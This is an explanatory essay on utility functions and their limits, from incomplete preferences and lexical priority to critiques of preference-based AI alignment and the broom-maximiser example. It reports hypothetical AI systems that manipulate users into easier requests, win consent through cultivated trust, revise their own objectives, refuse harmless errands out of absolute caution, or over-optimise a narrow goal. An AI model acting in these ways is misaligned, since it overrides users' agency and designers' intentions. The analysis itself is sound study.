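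Wang rejects this explanation, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Wang argues that the student would find the choice hard even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. That seems right, but he might know these consequences and still not know how much he cares about each of them.

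John Broome explains such cases as vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the law career is better than the musical one. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because it is not true that neither career is better, only indeterminate which one is.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He compares a fixed musical career with a range of law careers, from very badly paid to extremely well paid. Music is better than the law careers at the bottom and worse than those at the top. If there is a middle zone of salaries where neither career is better, its edges should be blurred, so just above it there will be salaries at which it is unclear whether law is better. At those salaries it is false that music is better,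 since it was already false at lower ones. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that music is better, and not false that law is better, then it is true that law is better. Law is therefore clearly better at the salaries where this was supposed to be unclear. So the middle zone can't have blurred edges, and because Broome finds sharp edges incredible, he concludes that there is no such zone.

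The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it, including Gustafsson, even though he defends completeness on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the counterexamples weaken Broome's case. A more modest argument for vagueness remains: everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so it is simpler not to add anything else.

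Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this goes too far. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. We can imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. Applying this principle to each sculptor in turn, back to the start of the series, implies that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

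Chang's argument looks like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that it makes the same mistake, because "comparable" is also vague. Chang had anticipated this objection and denied that the word is vague, but Elson finds her defence unsuccessful. If Chang is right, however, many arguments for incomparability fail to establish it, since they show only that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good.

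The woman's hesitation fits all four explanations, but they have different consequences for utility functions. If she doesn't know her own preference, she may have an ordinary utility function that she can't yet describe. If "better" is vague, it can be made precise in many equally good ways, each giving a complete ranking. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, no single function would represent her preferences correctly, even if we knew everything about her. Chang concludes that standard utility functions may be unable to model rational preferences.

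### A set of functions in place of one

Giving each career a range of numbers does not adequately represent the gap if she counts as preferring one option to another only when its whole range is higher. Suppose law and music each get 0.40 to 0.60, and law with the raise gets 0.41 to 0.61. The range for law with the raise overlaps with the range for music, as it should, but it also overlaps with the range for law without the raise. The rule therefore wrongly implies that she does not prefer more money to less. *Parity, interval value, and choice* also argues that ranges cannot represent parity.

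A set of utility functions works better. The rule is that she ranks B at least as high as A only when every function in the set does:

A ≼ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≤ EUᵤ(B) for every u in the set U,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. If some functions favour A and others favour B, she has no preference and is not indifferent.

Suppose her set contains two functions, one that gives more weight to money and one that gives more weight to music:

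| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Law with a $1,000 raise | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Music | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both functions give law a higher value with the raise than without it, so she prefers law with the raise. They rank law and music in opposite orders, both before and after the raise, so she has no preference between the two careers in either case. These three judgements are consistent. If each $1,000 of salary adds 0.01 to both of law's values, a raise of $20,000 brings them to 0.80 and 0.60. Law is then better than music on u₁ and equal on u₂, so she prefers law. By the same reasoning, she prefers music if the law salary falls to $80,000. Between $80,000 and $120,000 she has no preference.

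Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered something like this in 1944. They admitted that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives she prefers, and wrote that dropping the assumption would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They found this less satisfactory and did not develop it. The mathematician Robert Aumann took up the problem in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), and *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved the general theorem. For any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones, a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity if and only if some set of utility functions represents them by the rule above.

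The proof represents a lottery as a list of probabilities, so moving from lottery A to lottery B is a change in those probabilities. Independence implies that whether she welcomes a change does not depend on the lottery she starts from. If she welcomes a change, she also welcomes a larger or smaller change in the same direction, and if she welcomes two changes, she welcomes their combination. The welcome changes therefore form a cone with its tip at "no change", and continuity means that the cone includes its boundary.

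Any such cone is the region where a set of half-spaces overlap. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each one corresponds to a utility function and contains exactly the changes that do not lower that function's expected value. She welcomes a change when it lies in all the half-spaces, which means that it does not lower the expected value of any function in the set. Completeness adds that for every change, she welcomes either it or its reverse. Nau (2006) explains in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that the cone then widens into a full half-space and the set shrinks to a single function.

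The set is not quite unique. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ does not change the preferences the set represents, because whenever both functions give one option a higher value than another, so does their average. Changing the unit or zero point of either function does not change them either.

Aumann himself looked for one function that never contradicts the person's preferences. One example is the sum u₁ + u₂, which gives 1.00 to law, 1.02 to law with the raise and 1.00 to music. It correctly ranks law with the raise above law without it, but it also ranks law with the raise above music, although she has no preference between those two. Dubra and his co-authors note in a draft of *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, published under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), that we cannot recover her preferences from such a function. Anyone who maximises it will choose an option that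 she ranks below nothing else available, but may never choose some of the other options that meet this condition.

Suppose she could also teach music in a school, which scores 0.45 on both functions. Teaching is worse than law on u₁ but better on u₂, and better than music on u₁ but worse on u₂. So she prefers neither law nor music to teaching, and could reasonably choose to teach. But no weighted average of u₁ and u₂ ranks teaching first, because at least one of the other two careers always scores 0.50 or more. She would even prefer a coin toss between law and music to teaching, because the toss scores 0.50 on both functions, although she doesn't prefer either career to teaching.

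A gap can also come from uncertain beliefs. Suppose law is worth 0.5 to her for certain, while music is worth 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails. If she can say only that her chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6, she has no preference, and a small raise will not create one. Here she has one utility function and a set of probabilities. Nau gives a theory that covers imprecise beliefs and imprecise values together. The same mathematics describes a committee that acts only when its members agree, with one function for each member.

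She can use a set of functions to rule out some options, but often not to choose among the rest. If she picks freely among those, she might trade law with the raise for music, and later trade music for law without the raise, ending up in law but without the raise she could have had. Those who accept gaps in a person's ranking have to explain how she can avoid this.

### When one concern always comes first

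Preferences with lexical priority rank options the way a dictionary orders words, considering a second value only when options tie on the first. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, ranked equal basic liberties ahead of economic advantages. Such a ranking can compare every pair of options, but if both values vary continuously, no utility function can represent it because there are too few real numbers to score all the options in the right order.

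Suppose a person cares about safety, x, and comfort, y, and each can take any value from 0 to 1. She prefers whichever option has more safety, and if they are equally safe, she prefers the one with more comfort. Her preferences are complete and transitive. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function represents them. The proof supposes that there is such a function, u, and derives a contradiction:

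1. For each level of safety x, she prefers full comfort to none, so u(x, 0) < u(x, 1). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction. Choose one between these two and call it r(x).
2. Take a higher level of safety, x′. She prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), because safety comes first. Therefore r(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < r(x′), so different levels of safety always have different fractions.
3. Every number from 0 to 1 now has a fraction of its own. But it is possible to put all fractions in a list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it is impossible to do this for all the numbers from 0 to 1. So there are not enough fractions, and u cannot exist.

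The proof requires infinitely many levels of safety. If safety (x) is either 0 or 1 and comfort (y) is a whole number from 0 to 9, then u = 10x + y represents the preferences, because safety adds 10 and comfort adds at most 9. One might conclude that lexical priority is just a very large weight and that Debreu's example has no practical importance.

Lotteries show why this is wrong. Take three outcomes: unsafe without comfort, which scores 0; safe without comfort, which scores 10; and safe with full comfort, which scores 19. Suppose she can have the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability p and the best outcome otherwise. She refuses the gamble however small p is, because it is less safe. But its expected utility is 19(1 − p), which is more than 10 whenever p is below about 0.47. Increasing the weight on safety doesn't solve the problem. With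 a weight of K in place of 10, the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever p is less than 9/(K + 9), which is about nine in a million for a weight of one million. Whatever the weight, she refuses some gambles that have the higher expected utility. Her preferences violate continuity, which requires some p at which she is indifferent.

Her preferences still have a numerical representation, but it takes two functions in a fixed order. She compares expected safety first and considers expected comfort only if safety is exactly tied. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, credit Hausner and Wendel with working out in 1952 what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. The woman choosing a career also has two functions, but neither has priority, so she has no preference when they disagree.

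The main objection to lexical priority is that, once there is risk, two options almost never tie exactly on the most important value. Suppose one route to work has a 1.00 in ten million chance of a fatal accident and another has a 1.01 in ten million chance. If safety has lexical priority, a commuter must take the first route, even if it takes three hours longer. Comfort, money and time would matter only when two options were exactly equally dangerous. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must never kill, which might refuse to drive out for coffee because driving always carries some risk of killing somebody.

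She could respond by treating very small differences in risk as ties, but then her preferences can stop being transitive. Suppose she ignores any difference below one in a million. She will accept an extra risk of 0.9 in a million for a little comfort, and she will keep accepting the same trade. After a thousand trades, the risk has grown by about one in a thousand, which she would have refused if she had faced it all at once.

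Alternatively, she could treat any total risk below one in a million as zero. This keeps her preferences transitive but violates independence. She would accept a risk of 0.9 in a million for more comfort when there is no other danger. But if a coin toss came first and heads meant death, the total risk of either option would be far above the limit, and she would choose the safer one. Her choices would also depend on whether she applied the limit to one car journey or to a lifetime of them.

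A better reply is to give lexical priority only to rules that a person can be sure of following. It is usually clear whether a statement is a deliberate lie, and there are usually several honest options, which tie exactly on honesty, so other concerns can decide between them. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point about an instruction to shut down, which is much clearer than an instruction not to kill. This reply works for rules about conduct but does little for someone who wants to give absolute priority to an outcome such as survival. Few people seem to do that, since people will cross a street for $10 despite the small risk of being killed.

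### What optimising systems miss

Designers of automated systems must often balance several objectives. The software that plans a self-driving car's path typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. Wang observes that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. A weighted sum, like any single utility function, also cannot represent two options as incomparable.

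A common alternative is to list all the options that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. Wang cites a study that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. The researchers could rule out many policies because others were better in every respect, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

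But a choice between Pareto-optimal options isn't always hard. If the objectives are preventing atrocities and eating cake, then preventing the Holocaust and having a slice of cake are both Pareto-optimal, yet nobody would hesitate between them. The two baskets of fruit are also both Pareto-optimal, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options.

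Even if all the experts agreed on which values a system should follow, they might also agree that no exact set of weights is correct, and the system would still need one. People may also be reluctant to trust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard. And a system that learns from people's choices can misinterpret those choices. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after long deliberation, and the choice looks the same in each case.

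Wang says that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty. This seems too strong for indifference. Someone who is indifferent between Lisbon and Barcelona should take Lisbon every time if it comes with a free dinner, and someone with a gap may not, so repeating the small-improvement test would provide some evidence. Distinguishing a gap from uncertainty is much harder, because an uncertain person may also keep hesitating when one option gets slightly better.

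Wang proposes giving the system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it act on a preference only when they all agree. This is the same rule as for sets of utility functions, so it passes the small-improvement test, because a free dinner will usually be too small to make all the models agree. Wang has not tested whether the proposal works in practice. The proposal also shows that optimisation as such is not the problem, since each model still optimises. The system needs a way to keep the models' disagreements instead of averaging them.

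An AI system that recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. People sometimes do this by deliberating until they care more about one option, but Wang knows of no AI system that can change its objectives in a comparable way. The system could instead ask a person or pick at random, but a car cannot ask its driver about every difficult manoeuvre, and picking at random seems wrong for a choice like the Sartre student's. A system that could revise its own objectives, however, might also revise them in ways its designers did not want.

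The argument applies less clearly to large language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that these models only play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, even when they can take actions. This reply is less convincing for a model that books the flight to Lisbon itself. The studies Wang reviews had not looked for gaps in such models' choices, so whether there are any is an open empirical question.

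### When people have to choose

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually the people must pick one. Benavoli and colleagues show what can happen when the answers are incomparable to the person choosing. They assume that she has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and that when forced to choose she adds them up with weights w and 1 − w. She can't use exactly the same weight every time, so w varies randomly around an average, t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x is better than option y on the two functions. The probability that she chooses x is then approximately

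Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] ),

where τ measures how much her weight varies and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into almost 100%.

In the career example, let t be 0.5 and τ be 0.05. Between law and music, d₁ is 0.20 and d₂ is −0.20, so the numerator is 0 and she chooses each half the time. With the $1,000 raise, d₁ is 0.21 and d₂ is −0.19. The fraction becomes 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and she chooses law about 69% of the time. But if she chooses between law with the raise and law without it, both functions are higher with the raise, so she takes it every time.

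A system that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her changing answers as mistakes. It will also infer that her true utility function is the average, 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂, and so attribute to her an exact exchange rate between money and music. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system will model a fully rational person as irrational.

The result depends on how she chooses when forced to. The paper mentions other mechanisms with the same effect, but its own model does not entirely favour incomparability. It describes t as the weight she intends to use. If she has an intended weight, a critic could say that 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ is her utility function after all, and that she applies it unreliably. The model fits incomparability better if t is only the average of her weights and she regards none of them as correct.

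Whether the system treats her changing answers as mistakes affects how readily it defers to her. In the paper's model, a machine can act, do nothing, or let the person decide. If it is certain about what she wants and treats her choices as unreliable, letting her decide is never the best option, because she can only add errors. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn several utility functions. Letting a rational person decide is then never worse than the alternatives. If she also makes real mistakes, a machine that is certain of her utility functions still does better by not asking her, so deferring to her also requires uncertainty about what she wants.

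## The view that preferences are the wrong thing to represent

Even a set of utility functions represents only what a person prefers. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the wrong thing to represent, because a complete and accurate record of her preferences would still not show why she wants something, whether she benefits from getting it, or whether anyone ought to give it to her.

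### Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

Many economists assume that people prefer whatever they choose. Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools* that, on this assumption, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility as long as their choices are consistent. Knowing that people maximise their own utility would then not show whether they are selfish.

Sen distinguishes three motives that can lead to the same choice, as *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains. Someone acts from self-interest when she aims at her own welfare and takes it to depend only on the goods she enjoys herself. She acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own, so that helping them makes her better off. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right even though another option would be better for her.

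In Sen's best-known example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen. The reply is fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. But his anger suggests commitment, meaning that he wanted the large apple but thought it wrong to take it. The economist Geoffrey Brennan, whose view Peacock discusses, doubts that the example shows commitment, and the boy may simply have wanted not to look greedy. That doubt supports Sen's wider point, because all three motives would lead the boy to choose the small apple.

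The difference matters when someone uses the numbers to measure welfare. Suppose Dana and Erin both give money to flood victims, and the function

u = own welfare excluding any effect of the flood + 0.5 × victims' welfare

fits the choices of both. Dana gives because the flood distresses her. Erin gives because she thinks she should, and feels no better afterwards. If the victims gain 10 units of welfare, u rises by 5 for each donor. For Dana the 5 may be a real benefit. For Erin it is not, so a government that added up everyone's utilities would count part of the victims' gain a second time.

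Sen objects that economists expect one ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. Someone who had no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". An economist can reply that the theorems never required one function to represent all four, and can use one function for choices and another for welfare. Sen's proposal also keeps rankings, but adds rankings of those rankings, so that a smoker can rank a non-smoker's preferences above her own.

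More choices would also help separate the motives. Dana might take a pill that made her forget the flood, while Erin would refuse it because the victims would still need help. A detailed enough record of preferences may contain good evidence about motives. But to interpret it, we must already know that taking the pill is a sign of sympathy, and the utility function does not contain that knowledge.

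### Wanting only what one can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Preferences that change to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about people who adapt to poverty or oppression.

Suppose a village bans women from paid work, and a woman there sincerely says that she would rather stay at home. Her utility function assigns 1 to staying at home and 0 to paid work. The village lifts the ban, she tries a job, and five years later the two values are reversed. Her preferences satisfy the axioms of utility theory both before and after the change. If the only aim is to satisfy the preferences she has at the time, there was no reason to lift the ban for her sake, even though she would now object strongly if it returned.

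*Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, objects to overruling what people choose. Consider a woman who is banned from working and has come to prefer staying at home. Lifting the ban would not be paternalistic, since she could still stay at home, but pushing her into a job would be. Adapting to what is available isn't always a defect, either. A footballer who stops wanting to play professionally at forty has also adapted to what he can get, and is probably better off for it. His preferences and hers have changed in the same way, so we need something besides the preferences to explain why only hers look suspect.

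The problem is worse when whoever satisfies a preference can also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how an assistant could acquire an incentive to do this. Its reward R(s, c) depends on the state of the world, s, and the context, c, such as the user's current instruction. It maximises the total,

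U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

Suppose an AI assistant is rewarded for how well it does what the user asks, and it can get 0.9 for a shopping list but only 0.5 for a tax return, because tax returns are harder to get right. It then gains 0.4 whenever it persuades the user to ask for a shopping list instead, even if the reward correctly measures how well it does each task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant preferential gaps between different sequences of instructions, so that it tries to do well at whatever the user asks but has no preference about what that is. They add that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

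### What an informed person would want

Defenders of preferences can reply that the preferences that count are those a person would have if she were well informed and had thought carefully. This works well for mistakes. If a man wants to eat a poisonous mushroom because he thinks it is edible, that wish does not count as his preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this solution where people are learning facts or discovering their own tastes. They think it fails when people's values change, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

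The woman in the village might know every fact about paid work and still prefer to stay at home. Perhaps being informed requires trying the alternative. But a year in an office might make her love office work, a year in a convent might make her love prayer, and whichever she tried first would affect how she experienced the other. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more generally that preferences can't determine what counts as "full information". Someone has to decide that, using ideas about human flourishing that don't come from preferences.

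A person could consult her preferences about which of her preferences should count. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that these higher preferences can conflict just as ordinary ones do. Appealing to still higher preferences to settle the conflict starts a regress that either never ends or ends in an arbitrary choice.

These are good objections to the claim that idealised preferences avoid value judgements, but weaker objections to using idealised preferences, since every rival view needs such judgements too. People widely agree that ignorance and threats make a preference less authoritative, but they agree much less about upbringing, so the reply deals with the mushroom example but not the village one. If we could agree on the right conditions for idealising preferences, these objections would not prevent the resulting preferences from having a utility function.

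### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks economists rely too heavily on the concept of preference. In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'* (2001), she observes that they base their theories of behaviour, welfare and rationality on it. In her book *Value in Ethics and Economics*, she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They may love one thing, respect another, admire a third and merely use a fourth.

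This point is separate from incommensurability, because a person can rank two things equally and still value them in different ways. Suppose $5,000 is the lowest price a woman would accept for either her dog or her car. She should accept an offer to swap her car for a slightly better one, but she will probably be appalled by an offer to swap her dog for a slightly healthier one.

A utility function can represent a woman's refusal to swap her dog for a healthier one, as it can a preference for a fair coin toss, if the outcomes include the swap itself. But we would have to ask her about that outcome separately, and then about leaving the dog with strangers, paying the vet and burying it. Once we know that she loves the dog, we can guess most of the answers. Anderson's point therefore suggests that a list of her preferences is a poor guide to cases the list doesn't cover, though it doesn't prove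 that she lacks a utility function.

### Norms in place of preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think using preferences this way confuses evidence about values with the values themselves. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Honesty, health and beauty are "thick" concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

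Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct preferences by evaluating the options under several thick concepts, weighing these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then deciding. For example, an editor choosing between two research papers judges how novel each one is by comparing it with earlier work, and how clear it is by reading it. She might give novelty more weight for a conference than for a textbook, and sometimes she might find no way to weigh the two. A system that learns only which papers she accepts may not work out what she means by novelty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could help, since they learn roughly how people use such words.

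"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should aim to meet the norms that suit its role, and that preferences should inform the system but not be its target. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should, like any good assistant, admit uncertainty about what the user wants, avoid manipulating her and refuse to help her harm others. Suppose a user can't decide between law and music. An assistant that maximised its estimate of her utility might steer her towards law, whereas a good assistant would help her understand both careers and leave the choice to her.

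Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a language model's answers, they usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they would enjoy more. These judgments can differ. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories but still think it shouldn't reproduce them.

Supporters of utility functions can treat norms as preferences about how things are done. If a woman won't lie, her function could subtract a large amount for every lie she tells. But suppose that telling one lie today would keep her from telling ten tomorrow. This function ranks telling the lie above refusing, whereas someone who follows a norm against lying would normally refuse. A different function can match her refusal, for instance by always subtracting more for an earlier lie than for all later ones together.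 But that function misrepresents her reason for refusing, since she doesn't think a lie is worse for being told earlier.

Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about models that assign a private reward to following a norm. Some people decide whether to vote by asking what would happen if everybody like them stayed at home. A model that gives them a reward for voting can match their decision, but it leaves out the reasoning we would need to predict how they would act in a new situation. As with the dog, the utility function exists but generalises badly.

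### When norms conflict

Norms conflict just as values do, which is the obvious difficulty for the proposal. Companies often instruct their models to be helpful and harmless, and Spizzirri remarks that this instruction expresses the conflict between the two aims without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the assistant should give the answers, which would help the student pass; refuse, which might help the student learn; or compromise by explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

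Giving a system a narrower role reduces the number of trade-offs its designer must specify. A tutor, for example, should plainly not supply exam answers and doesn't have to rank liberty against equality. But the designer still has to specify the hardest trade-offs within the role, such as the choice a tutor may face between being honest about a weak essay and keeping a discouraged student in the course. If the system always settles such conflicts with the same weights, a utility function can describe what it does. Otherwise, the system needs some other way to decide.

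Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people a system affects should negotiate its norms. If they can't agree, the system could follow norms they would accept in a hypothetical fair negotiation. Each group could have its own system where that system's actions barely affect outsiders. Disagreement remains dangerous where one group's system can seriously harm another group, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agreeing on a few norms is still easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. That seems right for minimum safety standards, but it is less clear for questions such as abortion, where people disagree about the norms as deeply as about the outcomes.

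Norms can also adapt to oppression. The village that banned women from paid work probably had a norm about what a good wife does, and many of the women may have endorsed it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, so they require the agreement to be fair. But deciding whether the women agreed on fair terms raises the same question as deciding whether their preferences were informed.

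### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument from AI systems to companies, markets and governments. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users and the market measures quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues blame much of this mismatch on models that can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a fad, because all three lead to the same choices. They think written principles don't solve the problem, because people can write slogans into them as easily as values.

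One proposed alternative to preferences is a "thick model of value", which restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. One such model might accept only criteria that a person considers part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" if she wants wealth only as a means. Another might require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by correcting an error in it. That would help distinguish a change of mind from the effects of manipulation.

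Their main example is moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but say, when asked to reflect, that what matters is giving her the chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm identifies the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

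This agreement is impressive on such a divisive subject, but it is evidence that people found the method fair, not that it recorded their values correctly. Somebody who believes that the Bible forbids abortion has a view about what the girl should do. "Let her consult mentors" is a view about how to advise her, and people on both sides can accept it partly because it leaves open what she should do. If the interviewer dismisses the first view as a slogan and records only the second, the method has removed part of the disagreement without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

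### Values that change after training

Even a rich description of values may go out of date. Spizzirri's central claim is that no fixed description is enough for a system that becomes more capable and acts on its own. The argument combines three problems: facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, some values have no common measure, and a widely used system changes the world its designers had in mind when they described people's values.

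Consent illustrates the last problem. Suppose developers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important, and define consent as explicit approval. The assistant later becomes part of the user's daily life and learns to build emotional rapport. She approves things she would once have refused, because the assistant has cultivated her trust. Her approval still counts as consent under the original definition, which did not distinguish freely given approval from approval won by manipulation.

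Spizzirri argues that solving one of these problems makes another harder. Collecting more data about choices reveals more conflicts between values. Keeping several objectives lets the system postpone resolving those conflicts, but it must eventually act, and the data can't determine which objective should take priority. Both solutions also become outdated as the system changes the world. On this view, regular retraining only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri wants systems that can revise their concepts of value through continuing interaction with people.

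The argument proves less about numeric objectives than it seems to, because a fixed function can score the same action differently as circumstances change. For instance, it could give an action 1 if the people affected would approve of it at the time, after learning how the assistant had gained their trust, and 0 otherwise. This would cover the case of consent without retraining. It would also give the system a reason to influence what people approve of, but a system that forms its values through interaction could influence that too. Spizzirri acknowledges that such a system might drift or be manipulated, and that checking its values would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. The system also wouldn't close the gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose, which Spizzirri thinks nothing can close. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate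 for a bounded tool that people monitor.

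## The overflowing bucket and the view that maximising a written objective is dangerous

Engineers also write utility functions as objectives for machines to maximise. They only have to believe that the function describes the task well enough, not that people have utility functions. Some AI researchers think maximising a written objective is dangerous when the machine is very capable, even if the task is small and the function looks harmless. Their best-known example is a broom that fills a bucket until it overflows.

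In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills it, keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Yudkowsky used the scene in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to give advanced AI systems the goals their designers intend. Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, used it again in 2017 in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

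Soares supposes that Mickey wrote a program for the broom, with the objective

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty.

The broom's program is a maximiser, meaning that it predicts the average score each possible action would produce and picks an action with a high one. No real program could check every possible action, so Soares asks only for the best action the program can find with the time and computing power it has.

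Yudkowsky admits that a cartoon is not evidence about machines. The argument is that a capable system running this program would have a reason to keep pouring, and we can check this with simple arithmetic.

### Two faults in the program

Soares finds two faults. One is that the score omits almost everything else Mickey cares about. Soares writes out the beginning of a longer function that would describe Mickey better:

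| What happens | Effect on the broom's score | Effect on Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| The cauldron is full | 1 | 1 |
| The cauldron is empty | 0 | 0 |
| The workshop floods | none | −10 |
| It's funny | none | +0.2 |
| Someone dies | none | −1,000,000 |

The list ends with "and a whole lot more". The numbers are only illustrations, but if a full cauldron is worth 1 and a death is worth -1,000,000, Mickey should fill the cauldron whenever the chance of killing somebody by doing so is below one in a million.

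Yudkowsky says that people don't really have utility functions but asks his audience to imagine that they do. This assumption does little to weaken his argument, which requires only that Mickey prefers a dry workshop to a flooded one.

The missing terms would do no harm if the broom could only leave the cauldron empty or fill it and stop. Both functions rank a full cauldron first, so the broom would do what Mickey wants. But a more capable broom has more options. A full cauldron in a flooded workshop still scores 1 on the broom's function, but 1 − 10 = −9 on Mickey's. Yudkowsky explains that the simple function picks out the right action when there are two options, but not when there are many.

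The broom keeps pouring water because it maximises an expectation, which is the other fault. The missing terms only make it indifferent between a flooded workshop and a dry one.

### Why one more bucket always helps

Because the score is 1 or 0, the broom's expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1. The cauldron may have a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, adds that the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory wrong. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' name for the advice never to give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

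Suppose the cauldron looks full, and the broom gives a 1% probability to its not being full. Each extra bucket halves that doubt. After n extra buckets the expected score is

1 − 0.01/2ⁿ.

The first extra bucket raises the probability that the cauldron is full from 0.99 to 0.995, a gain of 0.005. The second adds 0.0025 and the third 0.00125. Together, the extra buckets can never add more than 0.01, but each one adds something and the broom loses nothing by pouring it, so it keeps pouring. Yudkowsky imagines a broom with the technology to cross the galaxy, which would dump enormous volumes of water on the cauldron to make the probability very slightly higher.

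A real computer's limited precision would not give the broom a reason to stop. If the program stores the probability as an ordinary 64-bit number, it will round the probability to exactly 1 after about 48 extra buckets. The broom would then be indifferent between pouring and stopping.

The result is surprising because the goal looks so limited. In Arbital's version, the goal concerns one cauldron, the broom must fill it by 1 p.m., and the score reaches its maximum of 1 once the cauldron is 90% full. The broom still has no reason to stop before 1 p.m., because more effort always makes success a little more certain.

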